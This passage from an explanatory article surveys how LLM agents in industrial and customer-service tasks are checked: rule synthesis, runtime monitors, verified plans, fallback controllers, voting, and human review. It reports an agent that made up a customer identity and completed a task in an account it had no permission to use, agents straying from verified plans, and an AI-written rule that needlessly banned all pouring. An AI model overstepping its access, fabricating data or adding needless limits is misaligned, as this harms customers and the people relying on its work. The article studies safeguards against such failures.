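A solver establishes that A implies B and B implies C. The search begins with the strictest candidate, provided it satisfies the intended rule, and moves towards weaker ones. At each move, a language model decides only whether the extra cases are acceptable. Moving from A to B adds cases with no supervisor, which has no effect on the pressure, so the search continues. Moving from B to C adds

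C ∧ ¬B = zero ∧ ¬closed

which are the cases where the gauge reads zero but a valve is open. Pressure could return, so the search stops at B. If the language model wrongly rejects a move, the plant gets a rule that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrongly accepted move can make the rule unsafe.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security rules for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged its choice safe in all 20 cases, while a majority vote among the translations gave an unsafe rule in five. When the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, it chose an unsafe rule in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. With only 20 cases, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the researchers confirmed at least three unsafe choices among 152 further rules. They checked their proofs in Lean, but the safety proof assumes that the language model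 never accepts a bad move, which can't be established in Lean.

People can also inspect the rules themselves. Dantas and colleagues report that 12 participants who tested VeriPlan, a planning tool for ordinary users, made better plans and were more satisfied when they had its built-in model checker. That sample is too small to show how often users would miss a wrong rule. Still, a plant can thoroughly review one rule about opening casings and use it for hundreds of pumps, whereas it would have to review every new list separately.

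### What the proof covers

A proof that a plan is safe covers every sequence of events that the formal model allows, including ones nobody thought to test. The proof also doesn't depend on which language model wrote the plan. If the plant switches to a new language model, the evidence for the checker and the rules remains valid, whereas a count of test runs without failures would have to start again. The new model may still write different kinds of bad plan, and so expose gaps in the rules that the old model's plans didn't.

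Xu and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover errors in relating the task to the real situation, omissions in the formal model, or failures of perception or physical execution. The accident at the Ciniza refinery involved all of these. If the crew's steps had been a formal plan, "close the suction valve" would have added the fact that the valve was closed, and "test the pressure at the vent" the fact that the pressure was zero. A validator would have accepted the plan, although the valve was open and the vent line was plugged.

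Engineers can extend the model to include such failures. They could specify that turning the wrench sometimes leaves the valve open, and that a plugged vent looks the same as an empty casing. A model checker would then find the sequence that led to the fire, and the engineers could add a pressure test that works even when the line is plugged. But the checker can only find that sequence if someone thought to include a plugged line in the model.

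## Does blocking unsafe steps make the whole task safe?

A plant can also use runtime enforcement, which checks each action as the agent attempts it and blocks any action that breaks a rule. This covers cases that a check of the plan misses, such as an agent that departs from its approved plan halfway through. But the agent still has to finish the job after a block, and it may not find a safe way to do so.

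### A rule for the pump

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the pump could look like this:

```
rule @no_unbolting_under_pressure
trigger
  unbolt_casing
check
  !safe_to_unbolt
enforce
  stop
end
```

When the agent calls the unbolting tool, AgentSpec intercepts the call and runs `safe_to_unbolt`, an ordinary function the plant's engineers wrote. The function returns "true" only if the pressure reading is zero and both valves are closed. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the function returns "false", the rule applies and AgentSpec ends the agent's run before the tool receives the command.

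The engineer could have gotten even a rule this short wrong. AgentSpec joins multiple conditions with "and", so if the engineer had written `!zero_confirmed` and `!valves_closed` on two lines, the rule would stop the job only when both checks failed. The agent could then unbolt the casing with a valve open.

Instead of a stop, a rule can trigger a request for human approval, a preset action such as reading the gauge, or a message describing the problem to the model so that it can choose again. Testing a condition took one to three milliseconds on average in the researchers' experiments.

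Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot, using dangerous instructions from ten hazard categories. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these same hazards, so the result doesn't show how the system handles a hazard that nobody listed. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, one rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

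### Stepping in early

A rule like the one for the pump acts only when the dangerous action is next. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that tries to act sooner. From 30 recorded runs of a task, it estimates how often each situation leads to each other situation. During a new run, it uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. The researchers tested it on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model:

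| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the model cut unsafe runs by 65.37%. Dantas and colleagues report a completion rate of 80.4% with warnings, but that is relative to the rate without a monitor. The agent completed 47.74% of its tasks with warnings and 59.38% without a monitor. Stopping at the first sign of risk made the agent much safer, mainly because it prevented the agent from doing much.

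### Counting only safe completions

Separate figures for safety and completion don't reveal how many tasks an agent completed safely. The safe success rate does:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks attempted)

The safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without a violation, can be very low even when a checker blocks nearly every unsafe action. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and proposes ten unsafe actions in each. A checker blocks 940 of the 1,000, or 94%. If the other 60 all fall in different tasks, 60 tasks contain a violation. In the remaining 40, the agent has to find a safe alternative after each block. If it completes only four of them, the safe success rate is 4%. A checker that blocked every action, safe or unsafe, would prevent all violations, but the safe success rate would be zero because the agent couldn't complete any task.

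In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked in three set-ups: alone, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a planner and a verifier that also had the company's rules. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions. The agent could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts per turn. Each model ran every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs.

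For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. The safe success rate nevertheless stayed below 5% in most settings:

| Model and tasks | Completed, alone | Completed safely, alone | Completed, with rules verifier | Completed safely, with rules verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
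| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers spot violations well but that agents rarely recover from a block. Agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. However, the paper's figures suggest that blocking was not the main problem. Runs with a verifier rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors. Safe success was also close to zero without a verifier.

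The most common violation was a made-up identifier. In one retail task, the customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account it had no permission to use. GPT-OSS-20B made up information in 93.7% of its retail runs. The published instructions required the verifier to approve every search for a customer's identity, since an agent has to search before it can verify anyone. The verifier therefore let this kind of violation through, and the 94.1% probably excludes most of these cases.

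Dantas and colleagues interpret the result to mean that agents look for another unsafe route when a verifier blocks the first. That may happen, but GPT-OSS-20B also broke a rule in every task it completed without a verifier. The researchers gave the finding their lowest certainty rating because no one has replicated the exact figures.

The verifier did clearly increase token use. The agents with a planner and a rules verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agents working alone.

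### Better rules and better models

Other experiments show that enforcement can leave more safe completions than this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used τ-bench, but replaced the language-model verifier with formal rules and a solver. For example, an agent can open an order only if it has successfully looked up a customer and the order belongs to that customer. If the agent made up the name John Doe, it would fail the second condition unless the order belonged to a customer with that name.

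The Agent-C system checks a tool call while the model is still producing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, that share rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These modest gains show that a strict check can help an agent finish a task if the check leads to a permitted action instead of stopping the agent.

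Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found that blocking forbidden calls slightly lowered task success. They tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with rules written in Lean. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, while guarded agents carried out none. Average task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when the system only refused the call, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and suggested what to do. The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest did worse with it.

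Agents still rarely recovered blocked actions. They recovered 34 after bare refusals and 48 after refusals with explanations, although the two versions together blocked 1,702 calls, including repeats. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues used Lean, without the language model, to search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value. A program can't repair a missing pressure reading this way, because someone has to take the reading.

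### Soteria: a verified plan plus a monitor

If an agent often gets stuck after a block, working out the alternatives beforehand could help. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes a branching plan, and a conventional program verifies it before the agent uses any tool. For the pump, one branch might lead to unbolting if the reading is zero, and another to further draining if it is higher.

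The verifier tests whether every tool call meets its preconditions, whether every path obeys the rules, and whether the plan can get stuck. For the last test, at least one branch must be open in every situation that can arise at that point:

what is known at this step → (condition 1 ∨ condition 2 ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or". If the plan has one branch for a pressure of zero and another for pressures above 5 bar, it fails the test, because the agent would have no branch to follow at 2 bar. The program reports the gap and the model tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

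During the task, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan as a flowchart. It can depart from them, but a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any that break them. If the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows the agent which steps are still open. The monitor is necessary because agents stray even from verified plans. In tests on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations when it had verified plans but no monitor.

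He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No enforcement: completed | No enforcement: completed safely | AgentSpec: completed safely | Soteria: completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

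Soteria had no violations, so all its completed tasks were safe. In customer service, it more than made up for the completions lost to enforcement, and the agent completed far more tasks than it did with no checks. Much of the gain came from handing fewer customers to a human, which Opus often did without a plan even after gathering everything it needed for an exchange. On file and document tasks, safe completions rose but total completions fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

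The comparison with AgentSpec is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% intervals. The absence of violations is also judged against rules that the researchers wrote themselves and corrected while auditing the results. With Opus, Soteria cost about two and a half times as much per airline task as no enforcement, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On file and document tasks, which need only one plan, it cost less than half as much.

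### What a rule on single actions misses

Steps that are harmless one by one can be dangerous together. *ProbGuard* describes a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a package. Either step alone is safe, but the danger grows with every minute the stove stays unattended. In a plant, three crews might each drain a pump into the same tank. Each job would pass a check that the tank has room for one pump's contents, yet the tank could still overflow. The check would have to add up the volumes from all jobs in progress.

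A rule that runs only when the agent takes a certain action also can't catch a skipped step if the agent never takes that action. After the repair, someone has to close the drain valve. An engineer can require the valve to be closed before the pump restarts, but that rule never runs if the agent declares the job finished without trying to restart the pump. AgentSpec can check a rule when the agent finishes, which would reveal the open valve, but only at the end. Soteria checks in advance that every path through the plan includes the required follow-up. In its file tasks, for example, the agent must read back each file it has written.

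Stopping can be dangerous too. If a monitor shuts down the household robot while it is fetching the package, the stove stays on. An agent that stops between opening a drain and closing it leaves the liquid running. A preset action can also be crude. One rule o1 wrote for self-driving cars stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

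### Handing over to a proven controller

Safety engineers have an older answer to this problem, the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe within stated limits can take over. A third program determines when to switch, which must be while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

Suppose an agent controls the filling of a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level rises by at most 0.1 metres a minute, the fallback needs five minutes to close the inlet valve, and the switching program checks the level once a minute. The fallback must take over at the latest at

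10 − 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 9.4 metres

The guarantee depends on the flow limit, the valve and the level sensor, so nobody needs to know why the agent kept filling the tank. If the sensor reads 0.7 metres too low, the tank will already have overflowed by the time the fallback takes over.

Sometimes engineers can't prove a fallback safe in advance. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) cites the Black-Box Simplex architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues proposed in 2021 for such cases. In this design, the fallback keeps proposing a short sequence of commands that would bring the system to safety. The main controller may take its next step only if a program confirms that a safe sequence would still be available afterwards. If not, the system carries out the last sequence that passed the check. This allows more sophisticated fallbacks, but the program needs an accurate model of the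 system and enough time to run the check.

An estimated probability is a weaker basis for deciding when to switch. In ProbGuard's driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, but in one case the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. A threshold of 0.7 gave 15 seconds of warning in the same case but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

Another option is to let the model work out how to recover, but the results depend heavily on the model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes simulated cars facing a blocked road. Claude Opus 5 reversed to make room and then drove around the obstacle, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B kept misreading the scene until the run timed out with a collision. Starting a recovery is also easier than completing one. In *SharedKV-BT* (2026), a kitchen robot started its recovery routine in all ten runs after a planned failure, but resumed progress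 towards its goal in only one.

Proven controllers suit tanks, vehicles and other systems with a few measurable quantities and a known safe state. A half-opened pump has no such controller, so the fallback is usually a fitter, who needs to know which valves the agent moved and which readings it took before it stopped.

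## Do small, separately checked steps make a long task reliable?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs to be blocked or rescued less often. Developers can try to reduce mistakes by splitting a task into very small steps and checking each one before the next begins. The simplest check is a vote, in which a program gives a language model the same step several times and compares the answers.

### How errors add up

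If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. To succeed 99.9% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of 0.999^(1/100) per step, or about 99.999%, which is one error per 100,000 steps.

Real tasks can do better than this because errors may cluster in the same jobs. If one job in 100 comes with a wrong drawing that spoils every step, and all other jobs go perfectly, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole job.

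Later steps can also catch earlier errors. *MASIF* (2026) traces what happened to errors inmulti-agent systems, where several language-model agents share a task. The agents corrected 20.3% of the errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. A catch-all group includes automatic retries, errors with no effect and lucky coincidences. If later steps caught 90% of errors, a 99% success rate per step would effectively become 99.9%, and a 100-step task would succeed about 90% of the time.

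On the pump job, the pressure check is the step that can catch earlier errors, such as a valve left open or a casing that did not drain. Once the fitter has unbolted the casing, no later step can undo the mistake.

### MAKER's million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that relies on small steps and voting. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time, working alone, usually failed beyond five or six disks.

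MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the position that results, which a program passes to the next call. No call includes the history of the game, so the prompt stays short however long the game lasts.

For each move, the program collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in these. In one such answer, the model treated disks under other disks as free to move. It found three legal moves when, according to its instructions, there should have been exactly one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

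The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Let p be the chance that any one answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that exact sequence has the probability

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with the probability

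p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of w. Every sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of winning and losing. The right answer therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and all s steps succeed with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At 99% per answer, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. For a million steps, this gives:

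| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all million steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The average number of answers per step is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the lead and p is the chance that a single answer is correct (0.99 here). For a lead of 4, that is about 4.1 answers.

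Voting on answers that cover many steps takes far more computation than voting on single steps, because two answers count as the same only if they match at every step. If each answer covers m steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, the computation grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per step and 500 steps per answer, that factor is about 150.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one short answer in a thousand wrong. With a lead of 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million. Even if every answer had been as short as the 256-token sample the researchers print, the model would have written about 800 million tokens. They estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars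 more.

This was a single run of a million correct moves, so by the 3/n rule the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about three in a million. At that rate, 95% of such runs would fail. The main reason to expect a second run to succeed is the formula, which depends on errors being independent.

### A plan that the researchers supplied

Every prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle, so the model did not have to work it out. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. An ordinary program could follow these rules in a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result in its article *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as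 the flawless execution "of a known plan".

The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about how reliably a system can execute steps, but almost none about how well it can break a task into steps. If a system like MAKER were given the maintenance assistant's faulty list, it would carry out all four steps very reliably but still omit the pressure check.

Meyerson and colleagues did let a model choose the steps in a smaller experiment on multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication is an easy test, because every valid way of splitting a problem leads to the same product and a calculator can check it, whereas a plant has no equivalent tool for checking isolation procedures.

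Voting on plans also requires a way to decide which plans match. In the Hanoi puzzle, two answers either match exactly or they don't. But one plan may say "confirm zero pressure" and another "check that the gauge shows no pressure", so a person or another model has to judge whether these are the same step, and that judgment can also be wrong.

### Errors that voters share

Even in the Hanoi run, the errors were not fully independent. Almost all moves took only a few votes to settle, but move 10,241 took 18. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg even though disk 2 was on top. One of these answers placed disk 13 at the bottom of the stack and another placed it on top. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the vote for the wrong move.

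Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves for which the first two answers were both wrong. If the errors had been independent, they would have found one or two at most. They found many more when a program repaired badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers instead removed some of the excess. An earlier trial had found no double errors in 10,000 moves, but it was too small to detect a problem that affects a few moves in a million.

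Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes cuts the chance of success from 40% to 23%. Requiring a lead of 10 cuts it to less than 2%.

Shared errors also reduce the value of each additional vote. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, n votes are worth only about as much as

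n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. Its author tried to make the errors more varied by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this did not solve the problem. However many voters there are, they are never worth more than 1/ρ. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten.

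To measure how much errors overlap, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so a majority vote of three hardly helped. Open models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6. (These figures describe an assumed score behind each vote, so they do not fit directly into the formula above.)

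With such a correlation, even an infinite number of voters leaves an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For voters who are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is still wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for one voter. Suppose the same correlation applied to steps that each model gets right 99% of the time. Unlimited voting would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.13%. That would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 87%, but a million steps would have practically no chance.

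MAKER's success suggests that its errors overlapped much less. Moving one disk by a fixed rule is easy, and most mistakes were occasional slips. Judging whether a claim is true or deciding which steps a pump job needs leaves more room for misconceptions that many models share.

Other studies of judgment tasks support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that three varied calls per legal document tripled the cost and raised accuracy by only 0.19 to 1.11 percentage points in one test, with no clear benefit in a larger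 sample. When models voted on behalf of citizens in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A plant that replaces its voters with more accurate models may therefore get fewer errors, but the voters may share more of the errors that remain.

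A plant can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of required approvals to suit how serious each kind of error is reduced losses by about 13%, and that also accounting for correlations increased the reduction to about 16%. If a false "safe to unbolt" can kill someone and a false alarm only causes a delay, the plant should require every voter to approve. Suppose each of five voters wrongly approves a dangerous list 25% of the time. All five will approve it about once in a thousand times if their errors are independent, but 25% of the time if they always err together.

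### Steps that no sample contains

If 60 of 100 lists omit the pressure check, a majority vote removes it even though 40 lists include it. If all 100 omit it, no voting rule can add it, because a vote can only choose among the answers it receives. To find omissions, it makes more sense to keep every item that appears in any answer and then remove the unnecessary ones.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) did this for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis. An engineer first lists the parts that control a system, such as sensors, controllers and actuators (parts that act on the physical world, such as a motorised valve). The engineer then considers how each combination of parts could produce an unsafe action. If a part is missing from the list, the engineer will miss every hazard that involves it.

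The researchers had four models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, find the parts in 100 patents. They asked each model for the complete list using up to four differently worded questions, and a program merged the answers.

| Method | Recall (real parts found) | Precision (listed items that were correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One question | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two questions, merged | 87.8% | 33.1% |
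| Three questions, merged | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| Four questions, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four questions, then four validation votes per item | 81.4% | 73.8% |

With one question, the models missed 34.4% of the parts. If misses had been independent and equally likely for every part and question, the models would have missed 11.8% with two questions and 1.4% with four. They actually missed 12.2% and 7.9%. The second question therefore helped almost as much as expected under independence, but after that the models kept missing many of the same parts, and asking ten more times would probably not have found them.

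The validation votes removed most of the false entries, many of which were duplicate names for the same part. They also removed real parts, which lowered recall by about 11 points. That is a bad tradeoff for a hazard analysis, because an engineer can delete a duplicate but may never notice a missing sensor. After validation, the list for a system with ten parts would be missing about two of them on average.

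Once the list of parts existed, an ordinary program generated the combinations, which raised the average number of scenarios per patent from 4 to 111. The program does not skip combinations, but it can only combine the parts it receives. Chen and Fleming conclude that the results are not good enough for safety-critical work and suggest adding formal methods.

The method is also meant for cases where one document contains everything relevant. A plant could merge several lists for the pump job in the same way and give an engineer every step that appears in any of them. But if the pressure check appears only in a regulation that nobody gave the model, asking it more questions about the pump manual may never reveal that check.

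### Training models to check steps

Developers can train a model, called a process reward model, to score whether each step is right instead of counting votes. This grew out of process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution and not just on the final answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea through work by Lightman and colleagues in 2023 and Math-Shepherd, a system from the same year. People originally had to label the steps by hand, which takes a great deal of work, but Math-Shepherd used automatically generated labels.

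Researchers test such checkers with ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which experts have marked the errors. The checker must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Mathematics suits this test because experts can usually agree whether a step follows from earlier steps. The correct score for a step on a pump list would depend on the plant's valves, its rules and the liquid in the pipes.

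*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines step checking with voting. It splits reasoning text into goals, strategies, tactics, steps and operations, and records which parts depend on which. Programs check calculations, language models judge simpler reasoning, and people judge the difficult parts. Several checkers vote on each part, and a weighted total of the results determines whether the whole text passes. In the paper's worked example, programs make no errors, language models err 5% of the time and people err 30% of the time. The calculated reliability again depends on honest checkers making errors independently.

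Checkers of this kind assess only the text they are given, so one could approve each of the assistant's four steps even though the pressure check is missing.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a long task fails, engineers need to know which step to repair. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems to test whether language models could find the cause. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

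The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

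All three methods did even worse on long logs, almost never finding the decisive step in those with 93 to 130 steps. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did not reliably do better than GPT-4o. All these models are old, and current ones may score much higher, but the experts' own doubts show that the task is hard even for people.

A newer system, *POIROT* (2026), has the agents investigate their own failure. They must question one another before voting on which agent caused it, and they are instructed to blame only the original source, not the agents it affected. If they see nothing unusual, they vote for nobody. Involving the agents lets the investigation use what each one knows about its own part. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may share the misconception that caused the failure.

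Diagnosis is more useful when engineers combine the results from many failures. In one hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. A plant could use such totals to decide which part of its system to improve first. After a single accident with the pump, engineers would see in the log that the agent carried out all four steps as planned, and the decisive error would be in the earlier call that wrote the list.

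## Can people spot a bad breakdown by reading it?

The most common safeguard is to have a person read the plan and approve it, which is simpler than voting or trained checkers. In some settings the law requires this. At the plant, a supervisor would read the assistant's four steps and either approve them or notice that the step to confirm zero pressure is missing. Experiments with members of the public and with doctors suggest that reviewers often accept a plausible plan or answer that is wrong.

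### Editing a plan and supervising it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the plans were good and three had faults. One faulty plan put two currency trades in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a trade.

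The agent got the right result in 54% of tasks when nobody intervened, 53% when people supervised the actions, 47% when they edited the plan, and 56% when they did both. These differences were not statistically significant, but the averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also made all three good plans worse on average, and success on a simple alarm-setting task fell from around 92% to 79%. Supervision helped most with a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and raised success from about 5% to 22%.

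Letting participants edit the plans did not make them better at telling faulty plans from good ones. Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each good one. He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they were tidy and covered most of the request. The currency fault also depended on a formatting rule that participants had only just learned, so an experienced fitter reading a pump list might do better.

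### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

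The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The second group's average includes the three cases without planted errors, so the drop on the other cases was probably larger. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience offers some protection against bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. A maintenance assistant might write hundreds of good lists before its first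 bad one, so a supervisor would have far more reason to trust it than the radiologists had after ten good suggestions.

### Do explanations help?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

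| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with answers more, whether or not the answers were right. Sources improved people's judgment, although 189 of the 308 never opened one. Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers, which they accepted 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half.

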